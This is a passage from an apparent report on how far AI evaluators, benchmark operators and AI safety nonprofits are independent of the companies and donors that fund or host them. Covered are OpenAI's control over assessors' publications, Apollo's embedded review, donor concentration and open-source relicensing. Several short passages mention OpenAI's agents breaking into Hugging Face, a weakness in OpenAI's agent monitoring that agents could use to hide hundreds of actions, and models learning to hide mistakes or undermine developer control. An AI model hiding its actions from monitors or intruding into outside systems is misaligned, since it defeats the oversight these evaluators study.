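Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that does best on similar problems. Epoch therefore prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. It would be suspicious if a model did much worse on these than on the rest.

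This check can only catch a large advantage. A model that can really solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50, depending on luck. If access to the other problems had raised OpenAI's score by five percentage points, the check probably wouldn't have revealed it.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported from its own test the previous December. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or different problems. The released model was also different from the one OpenAI had tested. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, but it shows why a developer's own score needs an outside check.

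OpenAI's payment might have caused little controversy if Epoch had announced it at the start. Mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute knowing about the payment, and readers could have treated the December score with more caution. The secrecy clause prevented both, and OpenAI's exclusive access made disclosure more important. Epoch now publishes a list of its funders.

### LMArena and its leaderboard

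LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rate the models, much as chess players are rated from their games, and AI developers advertise their rankings.

In April 2025, the team behind LMArena announced that it was forming a company. A month later, the company raised $100 million at a valuation of about $600 million, in a round led by the venture firm a16z and the University of California's investment office. In January 2026, it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By then, it was selling evaluation services to AI developers, some of which also compete on its public leaderboard.

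Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the end of April 2025, just before the first of these rounds. They found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, training on this kind of data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related automated test.

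A developer that picks the best of many scores gains an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck typically moves a rating by 10 points in either direction. On average, the top scorer among 27 identical versions would then appear about 20 points better than it is, while a developer that submitted only one version would get no boost. New votes after a model's release gradually remove this error, but the developer still benefits from having found the version that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or useful one.

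LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It had publicly described its private testing since March 2024, and it argued that a developer who chooses to submit fewer models isn't treated unfairly. It saw no point in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use, but it was open to the researchers' suggestion to change how often each model appears in comparisons. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

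LMArena's defence that anyone could test privately is weaker than it sounds, because a university group can't afford to build 27 versions as a large company can. Helping developers find out what people like is still a reasonable service. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a public ranking should also reward the developers who use that service most. LMArena could make this much easier to judge by listing how many private versions each developer had tried next to its model's rating.

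The private testing was already under way when LMArena was a university project, so venture capital can't explain it. The project needed developers to supply models and probably wanted to offer them something in return. The investment has given LMArena a stronger reason to please the developers it ranks, because a company worth $1.7 billion needs to keep growing and those developers are its natural customers. The paper's data end before the investment, so they can't show whether this has changed the rankings.

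### Who decides what the public can read

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and the terms give the company a good deal of control. An assessor may use its work for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. It must also keep both its work and the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential material and check facts. But people can disagree in good faith about whether a sentence is inaccurate or just unwelcome, and when they do, the assessor still needs OpenAI's approval to publish.

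METR has found a way to disclose some of these cuts. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a test of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR used a similar statement after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the resulting report, but METR (2026) negotiated wording to describe what was removed. METR could also tell readers if it believed something important had been removed without being described.

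A third exercise had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI that summer to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The nonprofits couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but it gave outsiders much less to judge the company by.

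| Work | What OpenAI could hold back | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample contract terms, 2025 (OpenAI) | Any publication, by refusing written approval | Little by default, since the terms are confidential |
| Monitoring review, July–August 2026 (The Straits Times) | Sensitive information, and everything beyond a broad summary | Nothing about specific removals without OpenAI's agreement |
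| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 (METR) | Any non-public information | Whether important removals went undescribed |
| Apollo's embedded pilot, November 2026 (Zvi) | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | How the removals affect the conclusions |

### Apollo's researchers inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after a similar pledge from Anthropic. That month, Apollo Research argued that meaningful testing required such access, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that start during development. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,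 a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will get relevant code, training data and results, and can query versions of the models from different stages of training. It will publish two reports.

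OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it isn't technically feasible, would create a security risk or would expose its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI decides which of these reasons applies, and Apollo can't easily check a decision about a document it hasn't seen. Suppose a training log shows that a model learned to hide its mistakes but also reveals a valuable training method. OpenAI could withhold the log in good faith to protect the method, and Apollo would miss the kind of evidence it is there to find.

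OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches Apollo's researchers, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't report a problem to them confidentially. The researchers also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

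Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for cuts to Apollo's reports, including to the evidence behind a conclusion. In return, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the cuts weaken its findings. Apollo considers this right essential to the deal, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

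The other evaluators have different limits. METR can set its own priorities, but only for OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Zvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

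Critics think OpenAI has backed away from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what evaluators can see, or set different terms for each one. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given what Altman had already promised. The three may well resent OpenAI, but they had worked closely with outside evaluators and knew how the access worked in practice.

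OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and the company says it is already sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. That is a fair reason for some limits, since the same few organisations test models for several rivals. But it is a stronger reason to keep Apollo's researchers away from unrelated product plans than to choose which employees they may ask about safety.

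Readers should be able to judge the arrangement from Apollo's reports. For example, if Apollo concludes that training didn't encourage models to undermine control, a reader should check which training runs it examined and what OpenAI withheld about the others. If OpenAI withheld the reward data for half of the runs, the conclusion covers only the other half. Readers would learn just as much from how often OpenAI refused to confirm what its employees had said, especially if most of the refusals concerned the same question.

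## Measuring how far a project depends on its donors

A project that refuses venture capital relies on donors to pay its staff, and donors can leave more easily than investors can. Since 2022, two funds that supported forecasting or AI safety have closed. One lost its funding, and the other closed while its parent organisation was giving away more money than ever.

### Two funds that closed

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September, some of it for AI safety. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

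Some grantees also lost money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's representatives repay creditors by reclaiming certain payments the company made in the years before its collapse. A charity may have to return a grant even if it did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, which acted as fiscal sponsor for several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return a $1.25 million grant.

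Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund ended in a more orderly way. Coefficient Giving had planned to grant about $8 million to $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, which closed to applications in early February 2026. On 25 February, while still reviewing those applications, it announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its fund for AI.

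The grantmaker had plenty of money. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the grantmaker was on track to give away $2 billion that year. So a project that relies on one donor has to worry about that donor's interests as well as its wealth.

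### Concentration and survival

A simple measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the project's income. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If three donors give 70%, 20% and 10%, the sum is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. A project with a single donor scores 1, and one with ten equal donors scores 0.1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score. For 0.54 this is about 1.9, so the project's funding is roughly as concentrated as if it came from two equal donors.

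Survival is how long the project could keep going after losing a donor. If it spends and receives $2 million a year and has $1 million in reserve, losing the donor that provides 70% of its income leaves it with an income of $600,000 and a gap of $1.4 million a year. The reserve would last about 8.6 months (1 ÷ 1.4 years) if the project neither cut its spending nor found new money.

| Who stops giving | Yearly gap | How long $1M lasts |
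|---|---|---|
| The 10% donor | $0.2M | 5 years |
| The 20% donor | $0.4M | 30 months |
| The 70% donor | $1.4M | 8.6 months |
| All three | $2M | 6 months |

Eight and a half months leaves little time to secure new funding. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving aimed to send a first reply within six to eight weeks, and applicants who passed that stage would still have to answer questions and agree a budget. Staff who doubt that the money will arrive may take other jobs in the meantime. If half of the reserve came from grants for specific projects, the team may not be able to spend that half on general salaries, which would cut the survival time to 4.3 months.

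A project can do badly on one measure and well on the other. One with a single donor and three years of reserves has the worst possible concentration score, but it could publish a report that its donor hates and keep running for three years if the donor left. A project with 20 equal donors and no reserves may have to lay someone off after losing any one of them.

### Donors who hold the same stock

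Both measures treat donors' decisions as independent. If three donors each give a third of the $2 million, the concentration score is only 0.33, and the project can run for 18 months after losing one of them. But if all three made their money from shares in the same company and stop giving when the share price collapses, the project can run for only six months, the same as if it had lost a single donor who gave the full amount.

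The concentration score can allow for this. Let *S* be the ordinary score and *r* a number for how closely the donors' giving moves together, where 0 means it's unrelated and 1 means it always rises and falls in step. If *r* is the same for every pair of donors, and each donor's giving is equally volatile for its size, the adjusted score is:

*S* + *r* × (1 − *S*)

| Donors' shares | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
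|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Three equal donors | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Ten equal donors | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Finding more donors hardly helps in the last column. Nobody can measure *r* precisely for a handful of people, but a project can usually find out where its donors' money came from. It can then calculate how long it would last if, for example, everyone with shares in one company halved their giving. A project with the three equal donors above would last 12 months in that case.

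AI safety groups have good reason to run this calculation, because several of their largest funders own parts of AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, that other donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The couple therefore supplied roughly 80%, so Coefficient Giving would itself have a concentration score of at least about 0.64.

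Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's stake at about $500 million in November 2025, when Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation together came to about $21 billion. The stake was a small part of their wealth then, but Anthropic has since become far more valuable. Forbes later estimated that the stake could be as much as 0.8% of the company. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a 0.8% stake would be over a quarter of their wealth, assuming the rest hasn't changed much. Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety, has also invested in Anthropic. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe.

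Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, estimates that the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

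All these gifts depend on one share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Anyone who held only Anthropic shares lost around 40% of their wealth in those nine days, and the colleagues who might have replaced them as donors lost money at the same time. A donor who is still worth $50 million may give as much as before, but a project shouldn't assume this when it signs a three-year lease.

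Forecasts of the coming donations can also go out of date quickly. Berger told Smith that donations could reach about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public and their newly rich shareholders spent a tenth of the money each year. OpenAI has since put off going public, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026). A nonprofit that hired staff in September expecting OpenAI money would now have to find their salaries elsewhere.

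*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026, in The Next Web) argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. One advantage of this arrangement is that safety groups get more money as AI becomes more powerful and their work more urgent. But share prices can fall while the systems stay just as dangerous. For instance, investors might lose faith in AI companies' profits just after those companies have released models that nobody knows how to control.

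### Does the money soften criticism?

Some critics think safety groups go easier on AI companies when their donors own shares in those companies. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it and said Bass's post had drawn nearly 5 million views.

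Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Berger pointed out that the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient Giving. Tuna had earlier told Forbes that moving the shares into a nonprofit would dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest and let the couple spend any large gain on philanthropy. These replies deal well with the charge of personal profit, but they don't remove the dependence. If the nonprofit spends its gains on grants, grantees will have more money available to them when Anthropic does well.

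Employee donations raise a similar problem. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, notes that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). A nonprofit could therefore own no Anthropic shares, as the policy requires, but get most of its money from employees who hold them.

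Donors can affect what the public hears without threatening anyone. Suppose groups calling for strict limits on AI companies and groups that prefer voluntary measures each have a combined budget of $10 million a year. If donors who work in AI find the second view more convincing, its supporters' budgets might grow by 40% a year while the others' grow by 10%. After five years, the groups that want strict limits would have $16 million a year and the others would have $54 million. The share of the money held by groups that want strict limits would have fallen from half to less than a quarter, though every group would still be saying exactly what it believes.

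Defenders reply that people always fund work they believe in, and that Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another about AI policy. Some may well give to groups that criticise their employer. Governments and older foundations also fund this work and could reduce the influence of AI wealth by giving more.

There is very little direct evidence for either side. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a grantmaker might turn down a protest group for many reasons, and Elmore can't see how Coefficient Giving decided. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but it published her accusation and disclosed the funding.

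Moskovitz is a counterexample, at least in what he says. On the day Anthropic listed, he told The New York Times that the company and its competitors should slow down and stop racing (passage reproduced in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He said this while a nonprofit he had funded held shares worth billions of dollars. But one donor's public statement doesn't tell us which groups get grants.

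Safety researchers also still criticise Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. But to learn whether donations affect criticism, one would need to know how openly people criticise Anthropic when its shareholders pay their salaries. Findings about its competitors don't help much. Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, but a donor with Anthropic shares has no financial reason to mind bad news about OpenAI.

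One critic has proposed checking over five years whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI developers grow more slowly than AI safety groups in general. This test would be useful if it also accounted for how good and expensive each group's work was. Otherwise, slow growth might only mean that donors found the group unconvincing, or that it didn't need much money.

### The dispute over forecasting grants

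A donor that is independent of AI companies can still misjudge what its money achieves. In 2026, a forecaster who had ranked first on Manifold for about a year argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had put nearly $100 million into it, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. He thought donors who had spent that much should be able to name decisions that had clearly improved.

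He compared forecasting with other causes that the same donors support. Animal welfare groups can count the hens that no longer live in cages, and malaria charities can estimate how many lives they have saved. He saw no similar results from forecasting. He also thought that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly pay for forecasts on important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and tools. His explanation was that forecasting had become part of effective altruist culture. He thought it felt productive, whether or not anyone used the results, because people enjoy it and like being right.

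The head of FRI shared many of these concerns but was more positive about the results. He said that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions, but that he had to keep many details confidential. FRI had shown case studies to its funders and let them assess the value. He also pointed to public citations of its work and to the many people who choose careers partly because of AI forecasts. He thought it fairer to compare FRI with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread over many people and hard to count. He acknowledged that he was quite unsure whether forecasting research would achieve enough in future.

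The critic answered that people tend to overrate work that their job depends on. That applies to the head of FRI, but it doesn't make his confidential examples false. Another reader objected that FRI's defence relied mostly on its AI work, so donors should compare that work with everything else they could fund in AI safety, which is a harder test.

The dispute shows how little donors may learn about whether anyone uses what they pay for, since they usually hear about a forecast from the people who made it, who also want the next grant. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals listed evidence of demand from decision-makers as something that would strengthen an application, but didn't require it. Confidential evidence makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't check the grantee's claims or the donor's judgement.

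One participant suggested avoiding some of this by describing the confidential cases to an outside observer, who could then judge how much the forecasts had mattered. For example, a government agency might show the observer its outbreak response plans from before and after it saw a forecast. The observer could report whether the plan had changed and how much money the change affected, without naming the agency. Evidence like this would also help a project find another donor if its first one left.

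The closure of the Forecasting Fund doesn't settle the argument, because the critic was pleased by it but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. Forecasting projects now have to compete with other work on AI for those grants, so a project that helps AI researchers may do better than before, while one about farming, for example, will probably find it harder to get one.

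### What reduces dependence, and what it costs

The most direct protection is a bigger reserve. To survive for 18 months after losing its 70% donor, the project with a $2 million budget would need a reserve of $2.1 million. That is $1.1 million more than it has, and it would have to raise the difference on top of its normal budget. Donors may reasonably object that the same money could pay several researchers for a year, especially if they think the next few years of AI development matter most. A project that accepts shares should also sell them promptly, because otherwise its reserve may lose half its value in the same week that its donors' wealth does.

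Multi-year grants give a project time to find new donors before a grant ends, especially if its grants end in different years. But a donor that runs out of money can't pay what it promised, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered. Receiving all the money for a three-year grant at the start is safer for the project, but the donor then can't easily end the grant if the work turns out badly. The project may also be committed to a plan that no longer makes sense, such as building a tool that looked useful in 2026 but is obsolete by 2028.

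Capping any one donor's share of income can cost a project much of its budget. Suppose the same project decides that no donor may provide more than 40% of its income. Its smaller donors give $600,000, so it can accept only $400,000 from the large one. Its annual budget falls from $2 million to $1 million unless it finds other donors.

An ordinary cap also doesn't limit the combined share of funding from donors who own the same stock. METR once had a rule that came closer to this by limiting a whole group of donors. According to Barnes, it was open to donations from AI company employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses them altogether. A smaller nonprofit might not survive such a ban, but it could limit donations from people whose wealth comes mainly from one company to, say, 25% of its funding.

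Publishing the share of funding that comes from each group of donors, as Transluce does for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, costs less money, but some donors will refuse to give if a project reveals too much about them. It can also attract accusations like Bass's, while a project that publishes nothing may escape attention. If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose it in the assessments it affects. This helps a reader decide how far to trust a single report, but judging the whole organisation also requires knowing where its donors' wealth comes from. A nonprofit can truthfully say that no donor provides more than 5% of its income even if 60% of that income comes from people who own Anthropic shares. It could publish the 60% figure without naming any donors.

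## Keeping an open-source tool open when its maintainer has investors or is sold

A project can also depend on companies that give it no money. Many nonprofit AI projects run free software that a company writes, or keep their models and test data on a hub that a company hosts for free. Losing the software or the hosting can stop work as quickly as losing a donor, but this dependence won't show up in any calculation based on income.

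### From free software to a restricted licence

A young company often gives its program away under an open licence to get users quickly. It plans to earn money later, usually by running the program for customers who don't want to run it themselves. If that works, a large cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) may start selling the same service, which the open licence allows.

Suppose the company has 10,000 customers. Each year it spends $600 per customer on servers and $10 million on developers, so it must charge each customer $1,600 to break even. The cloud provider has the same server costs but doesn't pay the developers, so it can charge $1,000 and still earn $400 per customer. If half the company's customers leave, the other 5,000 have to cover the developers' pay, and the break-even price rises to $2,600.

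The company can respond by relicensing, which means releasing new versions under a different licence, in this case one that stops others from selling the program as a service. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that companies have moved since 2018 to licences that aren't open source. Users who object may start a fork from the last open version.

Foster blames pressure from investors for the license changes, while the companies mostly blamed cloud providers and other competitors. Both explanations can be right, because lost sales matter more to a company whose investors expect fast growth. But Foster has no evidence from any company's board discussions. HashiCorp, one of the companies in the study, was also already publicly traded when it changed its license, so any investor pressure there came from ordinary shareholders as well as venture funds.

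It's also unclear whether relicensing pays. Foster cites Stephens, an analyst at RedMonk, who looked at several of these companies and found no sign that the new licences had changed their financial results.

### What an open licence protects

An open licence protects the code that a company has already released. Anyone with a copy can keep running it, change it and pass it on, even if the company goes bankrupt.

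Later versions may not stay open. Under a permissive licence, such as the one Redis used to have, anyone may build the code into a product with stricter terms. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it open, so a company that wants to restrict the program normally needs permission from everyone who contributed. Many companies get this permission in advance by asking contributors to sign an agreement.

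The licence also doesn't cover the program's name, which is usually a trademark. It doesn't keep a free website running, give users copies of data stored there, or oblige anyone to fix bugs. For example, suppose a nonprofit runs its safety tests on a tool, and the tool's maker relicenses it in March. The nonprofit can keep using February's version indefinitely. But if someone finds in June that AI agents can break out of the tool's test environment, the company will fix this only in its restricted version. The nonprofit then has to accept the new terms, write its own fix, or hope that the developers of a fork write one.

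Restricted licences differ a lot in what they forbid. HashiCorp's licence lets organisations use its software in their own work but not in a product that competes with HashiCorp's, and each version becomes open source after four years. A switch to such a licence may hardly affect a nonprofit that runs the software only for itself, but one that hosts it for partner organisations should probably ask a lawyer.

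### Terraform and Redis

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other cloud services from written instructions. It moved Terraform to the restricted licence on 10 August 2023. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider. On 25 August, a group of users launched a fork called OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects on neutral terms.

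Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. The company behind it, also called Redis, wrote in 2018 that the program would always keep its open licence. It dropped that licence on 20 March 2024, saying that cloud providers were making money from the program and leaving the company to sustain it. Eight days later, Redis contributors from other companies launched Valkey under the Linux Foundation.

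Foster worked out who employed each project's contributors from their online profiles, email addresses and a lot of manual searching. The table is based on Foster's figures and covers people who made at least five commits (saved sets of changes to the code) in the period.

| Project and period | Regular contributors | Employed by the owner or largest contributor | Employed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
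| Terraform, year before relicensing | 23 | 21 (HashiCorp) | 2 |
| Terraform, year after | 26 | 24 (HashiCorp) | 2 |
| OpenTofu, first year | 31 | 10 (Spacelift) | 21 |
| Redis, year before relicensing | 18 | 6 (Redis) | 12 |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 7 (Redis) | 0 |
| Valkey, first six months | 29 | 13 (Amazon) | 16 |

HashiCorp lost almost no contributors because few people outside the company had contributed regularly. HashiCorp's own regular contributors had written 93% of the lines added to Terraform in the year before the fork. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr wrote about 80% of the lines added to OpenTofu. All three sell services to Terraform users, so they had a strong commercial reason to keep an open version maintained. The manifesto had the support of 100 companies, but only 11 organisations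 supplied regular contributors, so that support was a poor guide to who would do the work.

At Redis, the 12 regular outside contributors had made 54% of the commits. They stopped contributing after the relicensing, apart from a few small changes that were probably already under way. Of the 29 regular contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, 18 had worked on Redis. Having many outside contributors evidently didn't prevent the relicensing, because one company still controlled the project, but it gave the fork people who knew the code.

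IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025. Redis became open source again in May 2025, when it added the AGPL as a licence option for new versions. The AGPL is stricter than its earlier open-source licence because it requires anyone who offers a changed version over a network to share the changes. Redis's regular outside contributors had left about a year before.

These cases probably make forks look easier than they are, because Foster chose relicensings that had led to forks. Foster found only five lasting forks among the 18 or so recent relicensings, including OpenTofu, Valkey and Amazon's fork of the search engine Elasticsearch. Users of most of the projects had to accept the new terms, stay on an old version or switch to something else. Terraform and Redis were also so popular that large companies needed them. A tool for testing AI models that has 200 users probably couldn't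 count on a company like Amazon to supply 13 programmers for a fork.

### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Nonprofits rely on Hugging Face mainly for hosting, which nobody can fork because copying a hub's code doesn't copy its models, servers or visitors.

Until now, Hugging Face's investors have included competing companies. Nvidia took part in its 2023 funding round, which raised $235 million and valued it at $4.5 billion. So did the rival chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Because they shared ownership, none of them could easily have turned the hub against the others. In 2025, Hugging Face turned down an offer from Nvidia, reportedly worth around $500 million, to protect its independence, according to International Business Times. About a year later, it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia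 for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached Nvidia.

The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, by the calculation in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Bets $12.9B On Hugging Face*. At that price, Nvidia must expect the hub to grow enormously or to help the rest of its business. For example, Nvidia could use the hub to sell cloud computing capacity it has already committed to pay for, a possibility Asianet Newsable takes from a report by The Information. This is a bigger concern for users than the usual pressure to raise prices, because the platform may be worth most to Nvidia if it steers people towards Nvidia's products.

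Nvidia promised in a filing with the US securities regulator that Hugging Face will stay open, that people will be able to upload and download whatever models and datasets they choose, and that it will keep supporting other companies' chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also promised that nobody will need Nvidia's computing power to use the platform. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, traces this one to his social media account, and Nvidia also published it on the company blog.

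Nvidia could keep all these promises and still favour itself. Commenters quoted in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) pointed out that it could make models on the hub run fastest on its own chips. It could also cut the free storage allowance or show its own models first in search results. The filing, as quoted by International Business Times, describes the commitment to openness as "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", which leaves room to argue about what those practices are.

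Users probably couldn't enforce any of this, because they aren't parties to the sale. Nvidia's shareholders could sue if the company had misled them in its filing, but a later change of plan wouldn't by itself make the filing misleading, and shareholders might profit from the change. Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion in equity for Hugging Face employees who join it. This may keep people who care about openness at the company, but it also gives them a reason not to object.

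Competition authorities have more power, because they can go to court to block a purchase or accept it on binding conditions. The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the hub to harm its rivals, according to a Reuters report in NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine and may lead to nothing. Still, a binding condition that other chips be treated equally would protect users much more than a promise in a blog post.

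Governments could also make the hub less open. According to secwatch.observer's automatically generated summary of the filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions on open-source models could affect the platform.

Huang, who had made the promises, resigned on 11 November 2026. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern about whether a new leader would share his enthusiasm for open models. Delangue replied that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI "harder than ever". The commitments in the filing hadn't changed, but until NVIDIA reinstated Huang on 23 November, nobody outside the company could tell how much its next chief executive would care about them. EconoTimes reports that, as of 4 December, the two companies still expected to complete the sale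 in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it.

### When the new owner competes with the tool's users

Nvidia had already bought an open-source company, SchedMD, in December 2025. SchedMD's software helps run supercomputers, including some that matter for national security, and NDTV reports that the purchase made AI specialists worry about their access to the software. Nvidia has promised to keep it open and keep supporting it. Users can keep the released code whatever happens, but it is harder to judge whether those with rival chips will wait longer for help. They could check by comparing how long SchedMD takes to fix similar bugs on Nvidia's chips and on others.

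A tool's users can also lose features because other companies no longer trust its owner, even if the owner removes nothing. After SpaceX, which also develops AI models, agreed to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to their contract.

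What happened with Cursor could easily happen with a testing tool. If an AI developer bought the company behind a popular program for testing models, rival developers might refuse to connect unreleased models to its hosted version, since the results would sit on a competitor's servers. They could still run the open code on their own machines. A nonprofit that relied on the hosted version to compare models from several developers would be worse off, because it might lose access to half of those models even if the new owner kept every promise.

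### What investors have paid for

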